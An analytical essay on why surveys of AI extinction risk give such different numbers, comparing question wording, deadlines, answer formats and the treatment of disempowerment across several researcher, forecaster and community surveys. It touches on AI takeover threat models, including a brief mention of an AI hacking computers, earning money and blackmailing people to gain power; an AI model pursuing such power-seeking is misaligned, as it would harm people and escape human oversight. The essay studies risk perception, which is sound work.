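The 2023 ESPAI gives the cleanest evidence on wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The plain version, which produced the headline 5%, covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances". The loss-of-control version replaced that phrase with humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The 100-year version added a deadline to the plain one.

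Everyone also divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". For this question, they were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
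| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI to design weapons, for example. The loss-of-control estimate should therefore be no higher than the estimate for AI advances of any kind, yet its median is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 points higher. With samples this large, chance would produce such a difference in means less than one time in a hundred. The much smaller 2022 round had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

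Each researcher saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But the groups were assigned at random, so their averages should still have followed the rule. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a specific story more likely than a general event that includes it, because the story is easier to picture. Some researchers may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow.

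Either way, these answers are not precise enough to tell 5% from 10%. A difference of a few words in the question doubled the median, as much as it rose between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the survey. Like that rise, the doubling exaggerates the change in answers, because the share of researchers answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%. Still, it halves the ratio of the community's median to the researchers', from 5 to 2.5.

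The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was little more than half the mean on the plain wording. It should have been higher, because the question covers more outcomes than the other three and assumes that very advanced AI arrives. The most likely reason is that people also had to put numbers on four other outcomes, which reminded them how many ways the future could go. The median stayed at 5%, so the format seems mainly to have reduced the high answers.

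Wording has an even larger effect on when researchers expect advanced AI. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference of about 70 years. They note that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupation question came after several others about particular jobs. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is a century away should give a low probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, so the milestone a person has in mind could change their estimate.

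### Extinction and catastrophe

In the XPT, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Participants also forecast catastrophe, defined as in LEAP. The AI experts' median forecasts for AI causing these outcomes by 2100 were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%.

Switching from extinction to catastrophe therefore widens the gap from 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points but shrinks the ratio from 7.9 to 5.6.

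The medians also suggest that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all. Their estimates of that chance differed by a factor of 5.6. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe suggests that experts expected about one AI catastrophe in four to kill nearly everyone, and superforecasters a little under one in five, a difference of only a factor of 1.4. These ratios are approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

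According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team thought AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

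The choice of outcome can change which danger forecasters rank higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.13%, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

### Disempowerment

The arguments about deserts and remote villages don't apply to a future in which people survive but machines hold all the power. The summit and ESPAI questions included this outcome, but the XPT's didn't. A superforecaster who thought AI would probably take over but leave people in remote villages alone could have given extinction a very low probability without contradicting themselves.

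The Forecasting Research Institute left disempowerment out of its forecasts for practical reasons. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, many of them referred by effective altruists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute first wanted to define existential catastrophe broadly enough to include a permanent dystopia, but it couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether one had happened. It settled on extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

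A commenter named Ryan objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. He thought that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and the machines would keep some humans alive. He also thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The institute replied that its definition seemed to capture much of the risk the worried participants saw, and that their advisers had considered it broad enough.

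The participants' forecasts show how much the choice of outcome can matter. By the end of the project, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of 167. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. On that question the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32. The sceptics' median was about eight times as high as for existential catastrophe, while the worried group's was a little over one and a half times as high. The ratio between the groups was therefore about a fifth as large, but the gap in percentage points was 31 instead of 20.

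Community members differ in what they count as doom, and Ryan's proportions are one person's guess. If the summit attendees shared them, their 25% estimate for extinction or disempowerment would imply 5% for extinction alone. That would be 13 times the XPT superforecasters' median instead of 66 times.

The XPT has no superforecaster estimate that includes disempowerment. The nearest substitute is the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, which lowers the ratio from 66 to 12. It isn't a very good substitute, because AI might take control without killing a tenth of humanity, or kill a tenth without taking control. Still, both calculations suggest that a large part of the 66-fold difference comes from including disempowerment in only one group's estimate. The comparison between the community and AI researchers doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered questions that included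 disempowerment.

Disempowerment may mean different things in different questions. ESPAI counts only disempowerment that is about as permanent and severe as extinction. The summit asked about permanent disempowerment without comparing it to extinction, so a comfortable life under machine rule might count there but not in ESPAI. In its 2023 project, the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. It later acknowledged that this would include people happily choosing to rely on AI advisers.

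People often leave out "disempowerment" when they repeat the figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as AI researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years", though the question also covered severe disempowerment. The same review warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Dividing its 14.4% by the superforecasters' 0.38% gives a ratio of about 38, but this compares a mean for extinction or severe disempowerment with a median for extinction alone.

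### Deadlines

The XPT asked for the probability of each outcome by three dates. These are the medians that Hadshar reports, with the differences between them.

| Outcome | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction from AI | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
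| Catastrophe from AI | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

As in LEAP, a later deadline widens the gap between the groups in percentage points but narrows it as a ratio. The ratio falls fastest for extinction, because the two groups expected the danger at different times. Going by the medians, the experts placed more than a third of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while the superforecasters placed about 8% there. The groups differed less on the timing of catastrophe, with the experts placing 42% of the risk before 2050 and the superforecasters 34%.

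A survey after the tournament looked further ahead and asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts gave 6% and 7%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from 6 to 2.3 over the extra century, mostly because the superforecasters' figure tripled. Without the assumption, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the same experts 2%, a ratio of 9.

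Only 23 experts answered, and the later question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they suggest that many superforecasters were sceptical about both the size of the danger and how soon it would come. Similarly, in the institute's 2023 project, the sceptics spread the risk they expected over the next thousand years, while the worried group put most of it before 2100.

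Comparing answers with different deadlines requires some assumption about how risk builds up over time. The simplest is a constant hazard, which means that the chance of extinction is the same in every year that humanity is still alive. The formula is then:

probability over T years = 1 − (1 − annual chance)^T

The XPT experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, or about 0.04% a year. Over 1,000 years, the same annual chance gives a total of about 32% rather than 39%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.005% a year, or 4.8% over 1,000 years.

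Suppose two people both believe the annual chance of extinction is 0.04%. A surveyor asks one of them about extinction by 2100 and gets an answer of 3%. Another surveyor asks the other about the next thousand years and gets 32%. Someone who saw only the two numbers would conclude that the second person was nearly eleven times as worried, although the whole gap comes from the deadlines. If the second question were about extinction "ever", the answer would have to be close to 100%, since any constant yearly risk makes extinction almost certain eventually.

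The comparison between AI researchers and superforecasters might seem to mix time horizons. ESPAI's plain wording has no deadline, and its median answer of 5% is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100. If the typical researcher was thinking of the next thousand years and assumed a constant yearly risk, that 5% would be equivalent to about 0.4% by 2100, almost the same as the superforecasters' estimate.

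The 100-year wording rules this out. Researchers asked about the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%, and their mean was only 1.8 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. If the risk is the same every year, 5% over 100 years comes to about 3.9% by 2100, which is still 10 times the superforecasters' figure. Matching the deadlines also slightly widens the gap between the community and the researchers, since the community's 25% is 5 times 5% but about 6.5 times 3.9%.

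If the hazard were constant, a 5% chance in the next century would mean a 40% chance over the next thousand years, yet the researchers' median for all time was 5%. They may see AI as a single dangerous transition, after which humanity is either gone or fairly safe. That view is reasonable, and if they hold it, the constant-hazard conversion doesn't apply to their answers. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline, or assumed one when the question gave none.

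The XPT forecasts don't fit a constant hazard either. The superforecasters' medians imply that the yearly risk of extinction from AI is nearly five times as high after 2050 as between 2030 and 2050, whereas the experts' medians imply that it falls by about a third. The conversion is best used to check whether a difference in deadlines could matter much, and often it couldn't. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over roughly the century to 2120. Moving his deadline to 2100 lowers this only to about 8%. His figure is much higher than the superforecasters' because he had different beliefs about AI and counted anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, a much broader outcome than extinction.

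### Asking for a date instead of a probability

Surveys can fix a date and ask for the probability, or fix a probability and ask for the date. AI researchers' answers to the two kinds of question don't seem to fit together, as answers from someone with consistent beliefs should. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 50% point was 34 years away among people who gave probabilities and 17 years away among those who gave dates.

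If the yearly chance were constant, those answers would mean an 18% probability of such machines within ten years under one format and 33% under the other. The 2016 and 2022 rounds found an effect in the same direction.

The main surveys of AI catastrophe all ask for probabilities, so the difference between asking for dates and asking for probabilities can't explain the gap between their figures. But rationalists and effective altruists often talk about AI in terms of dates, and someone who informally compared those dates with outsiders' probabilities might think the community expected advanced AI much sooner, even if both groups had the same beliefs.

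The effect doesn't always appear. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have experiences of their own, such as pleasure and pain. They also used both formats and, after fitting a curve to each person's answers, found no significant difference between the formats, or between researchers and the public.

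This study comes closer than most to the experiment that would settle the question of the gap, because it varied the question format among both the public and researchers. In the raw medians, the format changed which group looked more confident. The public gave a 60% probability of AI experience by 2100, compared with the researchers' 70%. But when people gave dates instead, the public put a 90% chance at 2075, earlier than the researchers' 2100.

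The likely reason is that people who had to give dates could not choose "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have produced earlier forecasts. The public had more reason to choose it, since its median probability that AI would never have experiences was 25%, compared with 10% among the researchers. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that something never happens cannot name a year by which it is 90% likely. If the format forces people to name one anyway, the forecasts understate scepticism more for the more sceptical group.

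The problem would be worse for extinction. In 2023, 53% of the AI researchers who saw the plain wording put the probability of extinction below 10%, so most of them could not have named a year by which it would reach 10%. A survey that required a year would make many sceptics look alarmed. ESPAI's milestone questions did accept "never", which Grace's team recorded as 100 million years.

### What changed at Harvard

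The survey of a Harvard audience, whose median was about ten times ESPAI's 5%, used a question that differed from ESPAI's in several ways. It took place in March 2026 at a public talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also co-wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk.

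The Harvard question added a parenthesis to ESPAI's plain wording. Respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the question covers only that kind of future. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and considers the two equally likely. They should answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to ESPAI's. The condition greatly changes the answer of someone who expects strict and effective regulation, but not of someone who thinks intervention is useless.

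Only the lowest of the seven answer bands was below 5%. The study calculated averages from the bands' midpoints, so a person who put the probability at 0.01% counted as 2.5%. An answer of exactly 5%, the researchers' median, would have gone into the 5–20% band and counted as 12.5%.

Each band also had a description in words. The 20–40% band was "possible but unlikely", which is how many people might describe a risk of 3%. Anyone who chose it for its description and ignored the numbers would have counted as a 30% estimate. The median also fell in the middle of the seven bands, where people with no particular number in mind might look first.

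Wide bands can exaggerate changes too. After the talk, the median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 54 of the 89 people had not changed their answer and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The audience was presumably also more worried about AI than people who did not attend, since it had come to hear that AI will kill everyone. Another survey question, on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, supports this. It used the same words as two earlier polls, with no probability bands and no condition about intervention. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording can't explain those differences, though the passage of time might explain some of them.

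Surprisingly, estimates at the start of the evening did not differ significantly between people who had read a lot about the subject and those who had read little. The talk may have attracted people who were already worried, however much they had read. The bands may also have drawn informed and uninformed people toward the same middle answers.

The organisers could have explained part of the tenfold difference that evening by giving a random half of the audience ESPAI's original question with a blank box for the answer. Any difference between the halves would have come from the condition and the answer bands, and the rest of the tenfold difference would have come from who was in the room and when they were asked.

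## Do the community's own estimates move with the question?

Most of the evidence so far about how questions change answers comes from outsiders. Community members have much more practice with probabilities, so their estimates might vary less with the question. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned them different versions of a question about AI catastrophe. The nearest substitute is a pair of surveys, less than a year apart, in which overlapping groups answered different questions.

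### Two surveys of the same field

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. They came from OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. Both survey questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", and people could type any number. In the first question, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20% and the mean 30%. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean 40%.

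For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The question about overall risk offered a list of 33 percentages, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

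The second survey should have drawn the higher answers, because its question was broader. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covers nearly everything in Bensinger's second question and adds deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes worse, and futures in which people survive but waste most of what AI could have given them. A reader pointed out that the question also covered a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that it was unclear whether respondents had read the question that way.

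Clarke and colleagues also asked how a catastrophe, if one happened, would have come about. The median respondent gave the three scenarios involving misaligned AI a combined 50%. Half of the 10% estimate for catastrophe is 5%, compared with 30% on Bensinger's question about much the same danger. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the real difference between the surveys is closer to sixfold than threefold.

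### Why the answers differed

Bensinger suspected that the list of answer options lowered people's estimates. Fourteen options were below 10%, which makes a low answer seem normal, and Bensinger had to scroll down three pages to see 65%. The middle option was 20%, compared with 50% on an ordinary percentage scale. Bensinger's suspicion fits the evidence from outsiders, who gave lower answers when they had buttons for small probabilities.

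The people who replied also differed. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The MIRI staff were far more worried than everyone else, with a median of 70% on the second question, but removing those five from the published answers leaves the overall median at 30% and lowers the mean only from 40% to 35%. Both surveys approached Open Philanthropy and the Oxford and Berkeley centres, and the 16 people from those three places who answered Bensinger had a median of 25%.

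MIRI respondents made more difference on the first question. People who named another employer gave a median of 10%, according to a comment on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, where Bensinger had let forum members guess the results in advance. Some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger also noticed that people with high estimates left more comments, which may mean that worried people were keener to take part.

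Chance could explain part of the difference. If the 43 people who gave single numbers were a random sample of the field, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from 10% to 25% on the first question and from 20% to 50% on the second. The first result is barely compatible with the other survey's 10%, and the second isn't.

Anonymity does little to explain the difference between the two surveys, because both kept names private. It might explain why Bensinger's figures were higher than most of the public estimates that one forum member had collected, since several people in the discussion thread thought that researchers understate their estimates in public to avoid sounding like cranks. One person recalled feeling uneasy about writing 65% in the 2020 survey when they expected reputable colleagues to write 10%, but they wrote it anyway.

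Respondents may also have known what Bensinger thought. He had just argued on the forum against someone's low estimate, and he accepted that this could have anchored people or made them more comfortable giving high answers. They did not simply follow him, though. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question, but only 58% of the 19 who replied did.

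Wording is another possible explanation. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder than "existential catastrophe", which some people take to mean extinction even after reading a much broader definition. Respondents may therefore have taken the broader question to be the narrower one.

The list and the wording seem the most likely explanations for the difference on the second question, because the difference remains when MIRI staff are excluded and is too large to attribute to chance. A survey that gave half of its respondents the list and the other half a blank would have separated the effect of the list from that of the wording.

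### How firmly respondents held their numbers

Many of Bensinger's respondents warned that their answers might change. One refused to give single figures and offered ranges of 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second, explaining that "my credences for this question are really unstable". Another gave 68% and 63%, to the nearest three percentage points, but added that a change of mood "could easily move me tens of %age points". A third wrote that "people shouldn't take these numbers seriously".

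Some also said what they would have answered if the question had meant something slightly different.

| What the respondent reconsidered | Answer given | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failures that happen only because AI is too weak to deliver a good future | 50% | about 15% |
| Counting safety research done by the people building the AI, as they build it | 15% | about 30% |
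| Taking "what the people deploying them wanted" literally | 56% | 38% |
| Not counting disasters caused by deployers who didn't care what happened | 96% | 85% |

Small differences in interpretation changed the estimates a lot, but these people at least noticed that the question was ambiguous and worked out how much that mattered. One forum member who was guessing the results raised their own estimate from 2.5% to 4% after reading a clarifying note.

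Practice seems to reduce the cruder number habits. About a quarter of the answers to Bensinger's questions were not multiples of 5, compared with about 1% when interviewers asked older Americans about an economic depression. Nobody wrote 0 or 100, and only 8% of the answers were exactly 50. But if someone's credence varies between 10% and 90%, typing 63 instead of 60 doesn't make the answer more reliable. Random variation would mostly cancel out in a median, but a format that pushed everybody toward the low end of their range would lower the median, and people with wide ranges have the most room to be pushed.

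### One word for several outcomes

Community members also differ in what they mean by doom. In a later poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser ranked scenarios from mass suffering, through extinction and bloodless takeover, to universal gains with growing inequality. Readers marked the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people who use the word every week can disagree about one of the main outcomes it is supposed to cover.

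The organiser did count disempowerment. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, he put the chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths at 15% and of disempowerment without mass deaths at 60%. His p(doom) would therefore be 15% by the majority's definition and 75% by his own, with no change in what he expects to happen.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that people also differ over the deadline, since some count extinction at any time in the future, and that many include nuclear war and climate change in their estimates. These ambiguities mainly affect the figures that people quote in interviews and at parties. They affect the 2026 summit survey's 25% figure less, because the survey specified the outcome and the date.

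Some of the community's best-known members dislike the number altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and perhaps the most prominent pessimist about AI, spent years trying to stop people from trading dates for the arrival of advanced AI, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) reproduces his objections. He argues that the probability depends on what people do about the danger, so a figure that assumes no particular policy is hard to interpret. Two people with the same figure may expect completely different things. Most people also lack the calibration training that would make their figure meaningful, and forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. He thinks the figure works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

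The same page quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who declined to give an interviewer a number because he wasn't confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are. One commenter defended numbers, pointing out that they let people check whether their estimates are consistent with one another. Another thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and objected only that "doom" doesn't distinguish between takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable in the future.

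If Yudkowsky refuses to answer a survey, the community's figures lose a very high number, whereas sceptical outsiders who decline probably remove low ones.

### Breaking an estimate into steps

People often make such an estimate less of a guess by listing everything that would have to happen, giving each step a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. The last column of the table is an illustration, not Carlsmith's own revision.

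| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Values that would double the result |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 92% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 46% |
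| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 46% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 10% |

Small errors compound when six probabilities are multiplied. If each is a tenth lower than it should be, the product is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, of the correct figure. Carlsmith lists several reasons to expect errors in that direction. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the product. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true when judging later ones. Someone living in a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage might give the fifth claim far more than 40%. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims were false, so the product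 is a lower bound.

He checked the result with a version that has only three steps, 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This supports the result less than an independent estimate would, because he had already worked through the six-step version and was deliberately trying to keep his answers consistent. The danger of using many steps doesn't make a direct guess better, since a person who simply says 30% may have overlooked how many things have to go wrong.

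Detail can also push an estimate up, through the same conjunction fallacy that may explain ESPAI's loss-of-control answers. Carlsmith's report describes how an AI system might hack computers, earn money and pay or blackmail people into helping it. A reader who can picture all this may think takeover more likely, although every added detail makes the particular story less likely. It is an open question whether this happens among people who read such reports for a living. Carlsmith himself, however, doubted the whole picture because it struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

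In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He didn't restate the six probabilities, so readers can't tell which of them had changed, or whether he had come to distrust the method. As the table shows, raising five of them by 6 to 12 points each would be enough. In 2021 he had written that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The new figure is above that whole range, which suggests that his view had changed and not just his mood.

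A more recent case shows how much can depend on what people do after the multiplication. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, admitted to having got an earlier number "mostly through vibes", and replaced it by going through a list of claims that would each avert disaster if true. A year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, repeated the exercise. The result of the steps had gone from 37.5% to 42.2%, but the final estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42%. (The later article gives 3.38% as the old figure, despite the earlier one's title.)

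Most of the rise came from a change of method. In 2025 Robins cut the result of the steps by a factor of eleven, to allow for superforecasters' low estimates, the long history of failed prophecies of doom, and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. The same adjustment to the odds in 2026 would have given about 4%. Instead, Robins took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on the 42.2%. A geometric mean with the same weights gives about 4%, and Robins acknowledges that a logarithmic adjustment would have been just as defensible, so the two decimal places don't indicate precision.

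### How much protection practice gives

When members of the community answer several related questions at once, their answers are fairly consistent. Respondents to the survey by Clarke and colleagues gave a median of 5% for the next 50 years, 10% for all time and 25% for all time if the community did no further work on the problem. Unlike the researchers in ESPAI, they saw the questions side by side and could keep their answers consistent. Seeing the questions together doesn't prevent a list or phrase in the survey from affecting every answer.

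The shifts in this section are mostly between a factor of 1.5 and a factor of 6. The public's estimate fell 600,000-fold with the 1-in-X blank, but there seems to be no record of anyone giving the community that format. A fairer comparison is with the students who judged psychiatric patients, whose average estimate was 3.7 times lower on the scale with extra small options. The medians in the two community surveys, 30% and 10%, differ by a factor of 3, or about 6 after allowing for the broader question. Not all of that difference comes from the list, but it gives no sign that years of practice made the community's estimates less sensitive to the question than the students' were.

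If the same list cut the summit attendees' answers to a third, their median would fall from 25% to about 8%, slightly below the 10% that AI researchers gave in the 2024 survey. But the researchers also typed their answers into a box, so the list would probably have lowered theirs too.

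## Does the gap remain when nobody is asked for a number?

All the distortions described so far, such as rounding down to zero or being influenced by a list of small percentages, can occur only when people answer with a number. If the gap came only from number habits, it should disappear when surveyors ask people to agree or disagree, to rank dangers, or to write down whatever worries them.

### What AI researchers worry about most

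*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, counting some in two or three.

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was a less common worry than hype about AI (5.1%). Another 4.0% named alignment and control (whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human control), and 1.0% named disempowerment.

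Those last three categories (existential risk, alignment and disempowerment) add up to 8.4%, but because they can overlap, the share of people who named any of them could be as low as 4%. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. One person wrote that AGI is coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team filed this under unspecified safety fears. Including that category and the one for advanced AI would raise the maximum to 12%, which still leaves the great majority of researchers naming something else.

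O'Donovan and colleagues distrust probability questions. They argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. Their main target is the 2023 ESPAI. They think its extinction question excludes other ways of framing risk, and they point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey.

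A person who cares more about slow damage to society can't say so by giving a percentage for extinction, but ESPAI also asked about other harms. According to Grace, the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction. The complaint about diversity also seems overstated, since ESPAI's answers on extinction vary very widely. Answers to the London question show how many different things researchers worry about, but not how seriously they take the things they left out.

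Asking people for their top worry about AI doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity, but is certain that it is already filling the internet with lies, could easily write "misinformation". Grace also has the impression that AI researchers often express more concern about other issues than about extinction. The finding that 3% named existential risk and ESPAI's median of 5% could therefore both be accurate for the same group of people.

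People can think an AI catastrophe is likely without worrying much about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but didn't list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. If people who think extinction is likely rank AI below other issues, researchers who give it one chance in twenty may do so too.

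Participation in the London survey was low. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are based on the same 99,516 invitations, but the higher one matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one matches the 4,260 whose answers were included in the final analysis. The fairest comparison with ESPAI, where 14% finished, is the 5,318 people who completed the London survey, or 5.3%.

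ESPAI paid its respondents and the London team did not, so the London survey probably relied more on people who found the subject interesting. It is hard to say whether that favoured researchers who worry about extinction or those who worry about society. If people who would have named existential risk were only half as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, which is still small.

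The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This looks like a disagreement about what AI will become, and it appears even though nobody gave a probability.

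### Agreeing and disagreeing

A smaller survey allows a direct comparison between safety researchers and others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
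|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
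| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first four statements, the safety researchers differ from both other groups by more than a point. All three groups agree with the fifth statement and disagree with the last. A surveyor would find a deep split using only the first two statements, but could report that the gap had nearly vanished using only the last two.

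If 77% of respondents think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think those risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both. The two views are compatible, since anyone who believes the risk is 3% and keeps hearing 25% should agree with both.

The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. So few people can't represent a field, but their answers to the first two statements are so far from everyone else's that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

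Other surveys besides Field's have also found doubts among outsiders. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That view alone would justify a low estimate of catastrophe in the next few decades, whatever a person's habits with percentages.

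### Does familiarity cause concern?

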